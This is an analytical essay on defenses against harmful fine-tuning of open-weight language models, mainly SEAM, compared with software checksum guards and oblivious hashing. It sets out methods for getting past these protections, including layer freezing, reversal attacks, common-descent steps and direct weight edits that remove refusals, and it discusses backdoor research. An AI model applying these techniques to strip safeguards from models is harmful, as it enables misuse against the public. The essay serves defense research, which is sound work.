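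Results for newer models are more mixed. Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. All four collapsed under the strongest attack, with harmfulness at 0.0% and capability between 22.9% and 26.0%. But under attacks of intermediate strength, both Llama models crossed the threshold that Wang and colleagues had set for Llama-2-7B. The smaller one reached 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% capability, and the larger one reached 12.6% with 35.5%. Both were still far less harmful than the undefended versions, which scored about 78% under the same attacks. However, an attacker would look for this middle range, where an attack is strong enough to weaken the refusals but too weak to destroy the model. Wang and colleagues tested only five attack strengths, while someone who holds the model can try as many as they like.

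SEAM also reduced some of these models' capability more than Llama-2-7B's, even before any attack. The larger Llama 3 model dropped 6.3 points, from 61.5% to 55.2%, compared with 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B. A developer who releases a model to compete with others may not accept a 6.3-point loss.

### Which term causes the collapse

SEAM trains a model with three loss terms, any of which could cause it to collapse. To find out which one was responsible, Wang and colleagues trained versions that each left out one term.

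Without the self-destruction loss, attacks barely affected the model's capability. Without the unlearning loss, the model still lost capability under attack, but less than with the full method, as expected if unlearning makes the attacker train further. Without the refusal loss, the model performed close to random guessing, probably because unlearning had already ruined it during the developer's training.

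They also varied β, the weight of the self-destruction loss. At the usual 0.01, the attack at five times the lowest rate left the model with 0.2% harmfulness and 25.8% capability. At 0.0001, the same attack succeeded, leaving the model with 67.5% harmfulness and 47.3% capability. Raising β to 0.001 restored the collapse, and the outcome hardly changed between 0.001 and 1. So the developer doesn't have to tune β precisely, provided it isn't too small.

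The version with a β of 0.0001 withstood the attack at 2.5 times the lowest rate, with 3.3% harmfulness and 48.7% capability. Because the self-destruction loss had so little weight, this resistance must have come mostly from the refusal and unlearning losses. In SEAM, these two losses therefore seem to protect the model from weaker attacks, while the self-destruction loss makes it collapse when an attack is strong enough to overcome that protection.

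Wang and colleagues also calculated 100 harmful and 100 benign gradients for a selection of weights and plotted their projections onto a plane. The two groups overlapped in the undefended model but pointed in opposing directions in the model with SEAM. A plane shows only a small part of what happens among so many weights, but the angles between the groups were also above 90 degrees in the other parts of the model that they plotted. The self-destruction loss should produce this pattern.

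### Planning the collapse in other ways

SEAM makes harmful training damage the model but doesn't specify how the damaged model will behave. CTRAP, a method that Biao Yi, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues published in 2025, sets the type of failure in advance. According to Wang and colleagues, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that it would repeat one fixed token (a word or piece of a word) after that step.

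With *s* as the size of the simulated step, the weights after the step are

*w*′ = *w* − *s* × *h*

The developer then measures the loss of the model with weights *w*′ on predicting the fixed token, and adjusts the original weights *w* to lower that loss. If the token is "stone" and the model gives it a probability of only 1% after the simulated step, the developer keeps adjusting *w* until the step produces a much higher probability. The released model should still answer questions normally, but after a harmful step it should answer all of them with "stone stone stone".

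CTRAP resembles MLAC with *K* set to 1, but it aims to make the simulated model bad at everything, not just the harmful task. It also doesn't need the harmful and benign gradients to oppose each other, as long as the simulated step leads to weights at which the model repeats the token.

A real attack takes far more than one step. If the collapse depends on weights close to *w*′, an attacker whose training takes a different path may miss it or pass through it. MLAC's protection lasted far beyond the steps it simulated, but it simulated 16 steps and had a narrower goal. Zloczower and colleagues argue that defenses against harmful fine-tuning generally weaken as the attacker keeps training.

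In *SDD* (self-degraded defense), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train the model to respond to harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant answers. A request for help with a burglary might get a good recipe for bread. According to Wang and colleagues, the aim is for harmful fine-tuning to then make high-quality answers less likely. In the *SDD* experiments, malicious fine-tuning markedly reduced the protected models' general capability, which left them unable to produce useful harmful content.

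### Where the failure happens

SEAM changes the values of the model's weights but adds no detector or other new part, so the protected model has the same architecture as the original and runs in the same software. Running the model without training it never triggers the collapse.

The collapse happens during the attacker's own training run. In the example with two weights, the attacker's update step causes all the damage. The benign loss would rise even if the attacker had written the entire training program, because the rise depends on the released weights and the examples the attacker chose.

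With a checksum guard, the developer's code does the damage, so a cracker who finds that code can delete it. In a model trained with SEAM, the update step of the attacker's own training program does the damage, and the attacker can't fine-tune the model without that step.

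## The view that a failure with no detector is harder to remove

A cracker has to find a guard before deleting it. Developers can make guards small and scatter them through ordinary code, but every checksum guard has to read the program's instructions as data. Few other parts of a program do this, so anyone who can watch the program run can look for it. A self-destructing model has no part that does anything similar, which is the main reason to think its protection is harder to remove.

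### Finding guards by watching a program run

Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, describe a tool that finds guards automatically. It needs only a recording of one run of the program, listing every instruction that the processor carried out. The tool then takes three steps:

1. Go backward through the recording and mark every place in memory that held an instruction or supplied data from which the program built one.
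2. Go forward from those places and mark every value that the program calculated from their contents.
3. Report a guard wherever a marked value affects which instruction runs next, changes code that runs later, or goes into the program's output.

The first step includes data as well as instructions because some programs store their code encrypted and decrypt it just before use, and a guard could check the encrypted copy, which the processor never executes. The third step covers more than yes-or-no comparisons, so leaving out the comparison doesn't necessarily hide a guard. The tool ignores values that depend on only a few bytes of code, since these are usually coincidences, but it warns the user if those values together depend on a large amount of code.

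Qiu and colleagues first tried the tool on seven open-source programs with no self-checks in their source code, including VLC and 7-Zip, and it reported none. In most of these programs, no instruction read or wrote the code that ran, which supports the remark in *SIP Shaker* that such reads and writes can reveal a guard.

They couldn't find ready-made software for the more advanced published schemes, so they wrote their own versions and added them to a small program that calculates a fingerprint of a text file. Four versions had 1, 4, 10 and 50 guards, to test whether the tool could tell apart guards that check each other. A fifth used the checksum as the key to decrypt part of the program. A sixth unpacked its code through 100 layers and checked it 50 times along the way. The last used the checksum to calculate a number that the fingerprint depends on. The tool found every guard in all seven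 versions, with no false alarms. The version with 50 guards took the longest, at just under four minutes.

Guards in a cycle are difficult to attack because the program keeps failing until the last guard is gone. Recording a run of the program removes much of this difficulty. The cracker doesn't modify the program while searching for guards, so no guard reacts, and the recording gives the cracker a list of all the guards that ran.

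The tool can miss guards that don't run. A recording of Chang and Atallah's typical run of avi2mpg, for example, would have revealed only 12 of its 136 guards. A cracker can record more runs, but can't easily know whether they have revealed every guard.

The evidence also comes mostly from guards that Qiu and colleagues wrote themselves. Two companies that sell tamper protection declined to give them access to their products, one citing possible bad publicity. The only guard they tested that they hadn't written was in a widely used internet communication program, which they don't name. The program used a checksum to calculate the address of a function call, so altering the code would have made it jump to the wrong address. The tool also identified this checksum.

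A guard can be hard to disable even after it has been found. In code protected with Themida, a commercial product, Qiu and colleagues saw a single branch instruction that served both a guard and ordinary comparisons elsewhere in the program. Overwriting it would have changed those comparisons too. And if a program decrypts its code with a checksum, deleting the checksum leaves it with the wrong key. But the recording also contains the correct checksum, because the guard calculated it from intact code. A cracker can therefore try to replace the calculation with that value, which keeps the rest of the program working.

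### What a search of the weights would find

A recording of a language model running would not help a holder in this way, because the program that runs the model always reads the weights as data and performs the same multiplications whether or not the developer trained the model with SEAM. The weights contain no checksum that a holder could correct and no instruction that a holder could delete to stop the collapse.

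The holder can still discover that the trap exists by calculating the harmful and benign gradients, as Wang and colleagues did for their plots, and seeing that the two point in opposing directions. But they learn only that harmful training will do damage, not which weights to change. A cracker who finds a guard learns where it is and often what value it should produce.

The trap would be easier to remove if it depended on a small part of the model. Whether it does can be expressed with the same gradients *h* and *b* as before. For a model with three layers, the effect of an attacker's step on benign loss is roughly

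change in benign loss ≈ −η × (*h*₁ · *b*₁ + *h*₂ · *b*₂ + *h*₃ · *b*₃)

where each product covers the weights of one layer. An attacker can freeze a layer, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged during training, and its product then drops out of the sum.

Suppose the layers' products are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step raises benign loss by 0.1, or by 0.06 if the attacker freezes the first layer. Now suppose the products are −1.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is the same, but if the attacker freezes the first layer, the remaining products sum to 0.2 and the step lowers benign loss by 0.02, so the attacker avoids the trap.

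SEAM's self-destruction loss measures the angle between the complete gradients, so it doesn't force the trap to run through every layer. Wang and colleagues plotted the opposing gradients for two layers near the middle of the model, so the plots don't show whether the trap does. Their attempts to escape the trap are better evidence.

### Attempts to escape by fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues adapted the attacker's fine-tuning in several ways. In one, they froze a block of middle layers in Llama-2-7B that researchers often consider the most important. In another, which they call a reversal attack, they trained the model to be harmful while also trying to turn the harmful and benign gradients back toward each other. The table compares both attacks with the ordinary attack on the model with SEAM. Scores are in percent.

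| Learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Ordinary: harmfulness | Ordinary: capability | Layers frozen: harmfulness | Layers frozen: capability | Reversal: harmfulness | Reversal: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 49.3 | 5.3 | 49.3 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 42.7 | 6.1 | 45.1 | 8.2 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 25.8 | 6.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
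| 10 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

Freezing the middle layers delayed the collapse. At five times the lowest rate, the model kept 37.3% capability instead of falling to 25.8%, but at ten times it still collapsed. This suggests that the middle layers cause much of the damage and that the other layers can still make the model collapse under a strong enough attack, as expected if the trap runs through most of the network.

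Harmfulness stayed below 7% throughout. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the remaining layers are less useful for harmful fine-tuning. Checking this would require running the same attack on an undefended model. They seem instead to have reused the undefended scores from the ordinary attack, since the scores printed beside this test match them to the decimal. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the resistance came from SEAM and how much from a weaker attack.

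Like the results with frozen layers, a test with LoRA suggests that training more of the protected model does more damage. When Wang and colleagues extended the LoRA corrections to more of the weight matrices in each layer, capability after the attack fell from 48.6% to 45.3% at one learning rate and from 47.7% to 43.6% at a higher one. Undefended models kept about 50% even when the attacker trained every weight.

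Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients made little difference. At 2.5 times the lowest rate, harmfulness stayed between 3.1% and 5.7% at every noise level, and capability between 40.2% and 43.1%. At five times the lowest rate, the model collapsed with or without noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the trap doesn't depend on the attacker following the harmful gradient exactly. This is a useful check that the trap isn't fragile, but noise was never likely to free an attacker from it. If *n* is the noise, the benign loss changes by about

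−η × (*h* · *b* + *n* · *b*)

The second product is positive about as often as it is negative, so over many steps it mostly cancels out and leaves the damage from the first.

Another attack came close to succeeding. It added a benign-data term, which rewards the model for continuing to do well on ordinary examples while it learns harmful ones. At 2.5 times the lowest rate, giving this term more weight raised harmfulness from 3.1% to 9.4% and capability from 42.7% to 44.6%. The final harmfulness was far below the 65.7% that the undefended model reached under the same attack, but only 0.6 points below the level at which Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised. The trap held in this test, but harmfulness was still rising at the highest weight tested, which gives some reason to doubt that the trap would always hold.

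The reversal attack left the attacker with a less capable model than the ordinary attack did. At four times the lowest rate, capability had already fallen to 25.6%, compared with 39.3% under the ordinary attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss landscape, which is the loss seen as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. SEAM's training moves the model into a basin on a surface so irregular that climbing from the bottom doesn't retrace the model's path down.

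This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly or report how the angle between the gradients changed during the reversal attack. If the angle hardly changed, the reversal term may have been too weak. If it widened and the model still collapsed, the trap would be more robust than the explanation requires.

### Tests by other researchers

The same team designed the trap and the attacks on it. Zloczower and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such results. They cite a study by Qi and colleagues in which changes as minor as a different random seed or different training data overturned the original conclusions about two other defenses, RepNoise and TAR. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses themselves, but SEAM was not one of them.

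Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study attacks designed to get around the trap, particularly ones that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities. They also lacked the computing power to test very large models. The models they tested had 3 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and they seem to have run the adapted attacks only on Llama-2-7B. In a larger model, the trap has more weights to run through, but an attacker also has more directions in which to move, so it's hard to say which of them a larger model would help.

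An outside test produced a much worse result for SEAM. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data in which one example in ten was harmful. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of harmful requests with SEAM and 76.6% without it. Wang and colleagues had tested the same proportion on Llama-2-7B and found 9.1% harmfulness with SEAM and 50.9% without it.

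The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM model on different data and for four times as many steps, and their attack repeated its training examples many more times. They also used a newer model, and SEAM had been less reliable on Llama 3 models in Wang and colleagues' experiments. One experiment measured the share of requests that succeeded, and the other an average classifier score.

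Kuo and colleagues don't report how capable the model was after the attack, so they may have counted some answers from a collapsed model as harmful. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 52.5% for harmfulness although its capability had dropped to 25.7%, about the level of guessing.

But a collapse seems unlikely with mostly harmless training data. In Wang and colleagues' test with mixed data, the protected model's capability stayed above 50% even when a fifth of the examples were harmful. They describe a gradual loss of capability as the harmful share grows, but their figures show almost none. Collapse therefore can't explain the model's low harmfulness in that test, which most likely came from the refusal and unlearning losses. If the same was true in Kuo and colleagues' experiment, their attack overcame those two protections without setting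 off the trap, which might still work against a later attacker who trains on purely harmful data.

### Entanglement in programs and in weights

Even if a trap has no part to delete, someone may still be able to undo it. Guard designers have also tried to make deletion useless. In the patent by Chang and colleagues, for example, deleting certain guards breaks the program. The program needs these guards as much as the model appears to need SEAM's trap, but a cracker can still replace them with the results they produce on an intact copy.

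Wang and colleagues added the SEAM trap to the ordinary Llama-2-7B, which was slightly more capable without it. The model's abilities therefore don't depend on the trap, and some change to the protected weights would remove the trap and leave the abilities intact. If the developer had published the original model, someone with the protected version could use the original instead.

When the developer keeps the earlier version secret, the holder has to search for an equivalent among billions of weights. This gives the model an advantage over the program, because a cracker can read the program's correct checksum from a recording, but no run of the protected model reveals its weights from before SEAM. The failed reversal attack is some evidence that the search is hard, but Wang and colleagues don't prove it. Their one theorem is about the accuracy of the gradient estimate they use in training.

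Spreading a behavior over many weights doesn't guarantee that it's hard to remove, either. Refusal training also adjusts weights throughout a model, yet Wang and colleagues found that editing the weights directly could remove refusals from Llama-2-7B, both with and without SEAM. Nobody seems to have found a similar shortcut for removing the trap itself, but the number of weights involved doesn't rule one out.

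## The view that a trap for one kind of training is easier to avoid

Someone who wants to make a model protected by SEAM harmful doesn't have to remove the trap, only find weights that are both harmful and capable. Wang and colleagues produced such weights by attacking the undefended Llama-2-7B. The protected model has the same architecture, so its weights could in principle take the same values. The trap makes those values hard to reach by ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but not necessarily by other means.

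### States and paths

A checksum guard compares the current code with the code the developer shipped, so the result is the same whether a cracker typed in the change, made it with a tool or copied it from someone else. A self-destructing model has no record of its original weights to compare with. Its developer has instead shaped the series of weights that harmful training passes through as it lowers the harmful loss.

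The path matters only because of where it leads. A model's abilities depend on its current weights and not on how it got them. If *w* stands for the released weights and *w*′ for the final ones, the total damage is

damage = benign loss at *w*′ − benign loss at *w*

whatever happened in between. A holder who reaches capable, harmful weights by another path therefore pays no penalty on arrival. With a guard, a change to the code it checks can make the program fail even if the change is harmless, because the bytes are different.

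Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that involve no fine-tuning on their SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B. One edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and the other leaves the weights alone and changes how the holder runs the model. On BeaverTails requests, the second method raised the share of harmful answers only from 2% to 6%, but direct edits raised it to 73%. The 73% figure favors the attacker because it counts a request if any of many variants of the edit worked, but a single variant chosen in advance still succeeded on 58% of requests. When they checked the model's general ability after one such edit, its score on a standard knowledge test had fallen only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

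They attribute this to how much harmful knowledge a pretrained model has before anyone protects it. An attacker therefore often has nothing to teach the model and only needs to stop it from refusing. SEAM's collapse depends on harmful training, which these attacks don't involve.

A developer can prepare for direct edits too. Kuo and colleagues' defense, ART, simulates such edits during training and makes the edited model worse at giving harmful answers. In a separate comparison, direct edits succeeded on 99% of requests to the undefended model, 98% with SEAM and 65% with ART. But ART did not make fine-tuning harder, which succeeded on 76.8% of requests with ART and 76.6% without it.

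### Removing something without finding it

A trap has no separate part for a holder of the model to find, but someone who fine-tunes the model isn't looking for one. The gradient adjusts each weight according to how much that weight affects the loss. Suppose a model has three weights and its refusals depend mainly on the second. If the gradient of the harmful loss is (0.1, −3, 0.2), a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.01, 0.3, −0.02). The second weight changes by far the most, even though the attacker never identified it.

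Ordinary refusals also have no detector, but they aren't durable. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently been able to undo safeguards of this kind within dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning. The same is true of unlearning, in which the developer trains a model to lose harmful knowledge.

A holder who fine-tunes a model also gets better feedback than a cracker, who can't confirm partial progress against a cycle of guards. The holder can measure harmful loss and capability after every step, and go back to a saved copy if capability starts to fall.

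*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical result on removing backdoors that nobody can find. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model's maker plants and can trigger with a secret change to the input. For example, a company could supply a tax authority with an accurate fraud detector, then charge tax evaders for small changes to their address that make the detector pass them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) had already shown that some backdoors are impossible to detect for anyone who can't break standard cryptography.

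Goldwasser and colleagues compare their solution to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last digit, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, including 3 + 4. Instead of asking for 3 + 4, the user picks a random digit, say 5, and asks for three other results:

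1. 3 + 5 = 8
2. 4 − 5 = 9 (one below zero wraps around to 9)
3. 8 + 9 = 7 (the last digit of 17)

The 5s cancel out, so the last result is the answer to 3 + 4. All three results are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with other random digits and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be 7, though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this kind of method removes backdoors from a model if the model is accurate on average, the inputs follow a known distribution, and the true answers follow a fairly simple pattern. The user can check average accuracy on a few random examples. The proofs cover true answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. When the inputs are yes-or-no values, the proofs also cover answers that are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, meaning one built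 from components that each carry substantial weight, such as a shallow decision tree.

Nobody has shown that a language model's answers fit any of these patterns. The theorems also concern a model's responses to particular inputs, whereas a self-destructing model answers normally until someone trains it. The theorems therefore don't give a holder a way to remove SEAM's trap, though they do refute the general claim that people can't remove what they can't detect.

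*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also proves a result that favors the defender. A developer can modify any neural network so that its gradient is zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. But such a network couldn't learn harmless tasks by gradient descent either, and a self-destructing model is supposed to be able to learn them. The proof also doesn't cover other ways of changing the weights.

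### Two losses can usually fall together

SEAM's trap works because the step an ordinary attacker takes to lower the harmful loss also raises the benign loss. But unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small change to the weights will always lower both losses.

To see why, scale the harmful gradient *h* and the benign gradient *b* to length 1, add them, and move the weights a small distance against the sum. With η as the learning rate, the losses change by roughly

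change in harmful loss ≈ −η |*h*| (1 + cos(*h*, *b*))

change in benign loss ≈ −η |*b*| (1 + cos(*h*, *b*))

A cosine is never below −1, so the bracket is positive unless the gradients are exactly opposed, and both losses fall.

In the earlier example with two weights, *h* was (2, 0), *b* was about (−0.5, 0.87) and the cosine was −0.5. The ordinary attack step lowered the harmful loss by 0.4 and raised the benign loss by 0.1. The scaled gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), which add up to (0.5, 0.87). With the same learning rate of 0.1, the new step is (−0.05, −0.087), and the losses change as follows:

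harmful loss: 2 × (−0.05) = −0.1

benign loss: −0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.87 × (−0.087) ≈ −0.05

The harmful loss falls more slowly than before, but the model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks instead of worse.

At this angle, a sixth of all directions lower both losses at least slightly, however many weights the model has. About 2% still do when the cosine is −0.99.

The argument extends to any number of tasks. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, used it to train one model on several tasks whose gradients conflict. They cite Désidéri's theorem that either some direction improves all the tasks or the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With two tasks, a Pareto stationary point requires the gradients to be exactly opposed, unless one of them is zero. Wang and colleagues' plots show the gradients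 opposing each other, but gradients can do that without being exactly opposed, which would mean a cosine of −1.

Even if the harmful and benign gradients were exactly opposed, that would only describe the losses close to the model's current weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of optimization methods, notes that in models like neural networks, a Pareto stationary point need not be the best available compromise. In a model with a single weight, the gradients would be exactly opposed if raising the weight lowered the harmful loss but at first raised the benign loss. Further on, the benign loss could peak and fall again, reaching a point where both losses are low. For SEAM, the attacked version of the undefended Llama-2-7B is such a point, although nobody knows how the losses change between it and the protected weights.

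The gradients also depend on how the weights express what the model computes. A model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 6 gives the same answers as one that multiplies by 3 and then by 4, but training changes their weights differently. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using two models with 6.9 billion weights, one of them trained on data from which its developers had filtered certain dangerous material. They fine-tuned both models on questions about dangerous biology. After 293 steps, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly and the filtered one 58.5%, which suggests that filtering had made the model more resistant. But when they first rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered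 model's weights could also make it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

The experiment shows that resistance to training can depend on a model's particular weights rather than on its knowledge or behavior. It doesn't show that rewriting the weights would disable SEAM, because neither of those models was self-destructing.

### Four ways to prepare for an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that this dependence on a limited region or a particular attack is common to the whole field. They sorted 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning by main aim into twelve anchoring defenses, including MLAC, and three self-destructing ones (SEAM, CTRAP and SDD). They then compared what each developer minimizes during training and found that these objectives follow four templates.

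All four start from an alignment loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. The Greek letters are weights the developer chooses, and *w*′ is the model after a simulated attack.

| Template | What the developer minimizes | What the protection is built around | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | worst alignment loss after any change within a fixed limit + λ × capability loss | changes that stay within the limit | 6, including Vaccine and VAA |
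| Information removal | alignment loss − β × harmful loss + α × removal term | the model's internal numbers at the time of the defense | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | alignment loss + λ × penalty at *w*′ | a short simulated attack | 5, including MLAC, TAR and CTRAP |
| Coupling | alignment loss + coupling loss | a trained link between harmful and ordinary data | SEAM and SDD |

The fifteenth defense, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead.

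In the robust-basin template, the developer disturbs the model during training and teaches it to keep refusing. Vaccine disturbs the numbers that pass between the model's layers. These disturbances may be the worst possible up to a certain size, but an attacker can make larger ones. RepNoise pushes the model's internal response to harmful text toward random noise, so later training has less to build on.

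The look-ahead template can serve either aim, depending on what the developer penalizes. Penalizing harmfulness after the simulated attack produces an anchoring defense, while penalizing the attacked model's ability to do ordinary tasks teaches the model to collapse. The coupling template involves no simulated attack and no limit on the size of the changes, but the developer still trains the link on particular examples at particular weights.

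The templates simplify some of the methods. Zloczower and colleagues write that every defense includes a term for ordinary capability, but SEAM's developers omitted this term and relied on refusals to preserve that capability. Zloczower and colleagues also place AntiDote, which trains a model against harmful LoRA corrections, under the robust-basin template in their table but under look-ahead in their text. Neither problem affects their main point that each developer prepares for a limited attacker and that nothing enforces the protection after release.

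A developer also writes a guard before release, but whenever the guard runs, it compares the code with the same stored checksum, however many times the code has been edited. In a self-destructing model, each training step changes the weights that the protection depends on, and nothing restores them. Zloczower and colleagues expected defenses to weaken as training continues, and in all 72 of their runs with defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start.

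A defense can still work against attacks that go beyond what the developer simulated. MLAC's protection, for example, lasted for more steps than were simulated. The developer's evidence ends with the templates, and only experiments can show how far the protection extends past them.

### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who work on image classifiers have already had to distinguish between blocking an attacker's search and removing what the attacker is looking for. An adversarial example is an image changed in ways a person would barely notice but that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes by following a gradient, as in fine-tuning, but they adjust the image's pixels instead of the model's weights.

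Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Each defense's designers had argued that it would hold even if the attacker had full access to the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which stopped the standard attack because the gradient it follows was wrong, random, or too large or small to be useful. Athalye and colleagues estimated a useful direction in other ways and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Four of these defenses, used on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy on attacked images.

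The adversarial examples had existed all along. *Defense Through Diverse Directions (2020)*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that this kind of defense makes them harder to find without making the classifier more robust, and that the two effects are hard to tell apart.

The comparison fits anchoring defenses better than it fits SEAM. Some anchoring methods are meant to weaken the harmful gradient so that training makes little progress. SEAM leaves that gradient usable, so an attacker who follows it lowers the harmful loss but also damages the model's other abilities. Like the classifier defenses, SEAM interferes with a method of searching for the result the attacker wants, but that result still exists.

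Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of obfuscated gradients, one of which is that attacks that don't use the gradient work better than attacks that do. On Kuo and colleagues' SEAM model, direct edits did work better than fine-tuning, but the gap was about as large on the undefended model, so it probably has little to do with SEAM.

### A direction can exist and still be hard to follow

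Even if a better path exists, a holder may not be able to find it or have the resources to take it. Similarly, some series of bytes is a working copy of a guarded program without its guards, but that hardly helps a cracker who doesn't know which series it is.

The common-descent argument also shows how a trap can slow an attacker down. When the cosine between the harmful and benign gradients is −0.5, moving against the sum of the scaled gradients lowers the harmful loss half as fast, for the same distance, as moving directly against the harmful gradient. At −0.9 it is 22% as fast, and at −0.99 only 7%. An attacker could accept less improvement on ordinary tasks to go faster, but if the gradients are almost opposed, every direction that does not raise the benign loss is slow.

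Curvature can slow training further. The calculation assumes that the gradients stay the same during a step, which is only roughly true of small steps. In the example, a step of length 0.1 lowered the benign loss by 0.05. If the slope of the benign loss in that direction rises by 10 for each unit of distance, the curvature adds ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 to the loss and cancels the gain. A step a tenth as long keeps 90% of its gain, but the holder then needs ten times as many steps. Slower training gives only limited protection, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety (2026)* describes it as practical friction that provides few security guarantees.

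The holder also has to measure the benign loss on some set of ordinary examples. A direction that preserves performance on those examples may damage abilities they don't cover, and each ability the holder adds to the set brings another gradient that constrains the step. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' attack with a benign-data term, the closest of their tests to common descent, stayed just below the level they count as a success.

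Some defenses have also held up better than the general argument suggests. Two of the nine classifier defenses didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. The better of them trained the classifier on adversarial examples and kept 47% accuracy under attack, though Athalye and colleagues note that such training gives limited protection against other kinds of changes to the image. Among the defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested, VAA kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr-7B, at or below 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 throughout the attack. VAA follows the robust-basin template, so it too has a limited region. It also lowered the model's starting capability to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

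Henderson and colleagues only wanted to make harmful adaptation harder, as a supplement to other safeguards such as access controls. By that standard, the common-descent argument defeats a self-destructing model only if someone can follow the direction with little effort. But a holder of the model will choose the easiest method available, and for Kuo and colleagues' SEAM model, that was a direct edit with no training.

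## The view that the two mechanisms differ only in degree

The difference between a guard and a self-destructing model may be one of degree, because some designs fall between having a detector and lacking one. Software developers have built protections that never read the program's code or never compare anything, and two recent model defenses add new parts to the model. In the arguments for and against self-destructing models, however, a protection either has a detector or lacks one.

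No single author has argued for this view. It comes from comparing designs from the two fields, whose designers had other purposes.

### Hashing what a program computes

Qiu and colleagues' tool can find checksum guards because the guards read the program's instructions as data. *Oblivious hashing* (Chen, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2002) proposed a check that computes a number, called a hash, from the values the program produces as it runs, rather than from its instructions.

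Suppose a program sets *x* to 5, adds 3 and doubles the result. The developer includes a hash that starts at 0. After each step, the program triples the hash and adds *x* to it. A cracker then changes the second step to add 4 instead of 3.

| After the program has | Original *x* | Original hash | Altered *x* | Altered hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set *x* to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| added 3 (or 4) | 8 | 23 | 9 | 24 |
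| doubled *x* | 16 | 85 | 18 | 90 |

The developer knows that the hash should end at 85, so 90 reveals the edit without any inspection of the code. In sample code from *Iterated Transformations and Quantitative Metrics for Software Protection*, by Jakubowski, Saw and Venkatesan, each side of a branch also adds its own number to the hash, so the hash records the route the program took. The program can compare the final hash with a stored value or use it to decrypt something it needs.

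The developer has to know the correct hash in advance, which is impossible if *x* depends on what the user types. The program that expires on 17 August has a similar problem. If a cracker makes its date check always return "not expired", the program follows the same route, and so produces the same hash, as a legitimate copy used in July. Including the date in the hash would catch the edit, but then the correct hash would change every day.

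One solution is to call a function with fixed inputs that the developer chose and compare the resulting hash with the expected one. *Integrity ordainment and ascertainment of computer-executable instructions*, a patent by the same team (Sinha, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2008), describes this method. For example, the program could give its date check the date 18 August and fail unless the hash matches that of a run that ended in "expired". This works for functions whose behavior depends only on their inputs. Another solution, from Jakubowski and colleagues, is to include two differently written copies of the same code and compare their hashes as they run. The developer then doesn't need to know the correct hash, and a cracker has to alter both copies consistently.

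Even so, many instructions depend on unpredictable data. *Practical Integrity Protection with Oblivious Hashing* describes a tool that automatically finds the instructions that oblivious hashing can cover, and extends the method to some branches that depend on unpredictable data. For instructions that use such data directly, the tool uses ordinary checksums, which read code and so reintroduce the behavior that reveals guards. The combination added 66% to the running time of programs that don't use the processor heavily.

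With oblivious hashing, a cracker can still look for the instructions that update the hash and the place where the program uses it. Jacob, Jakubowski and Venkatesan (2007) acknowledge in *Towards integral binary execution* that a cracker may be able to find and remove these checks, because oblivious hashing doesn't hide them. A developer can apply the method twice, so that a second hash covers both the program and the first hash. As with guards that check each other, the cracker then has more checks to remove but can look for the same kind of code.

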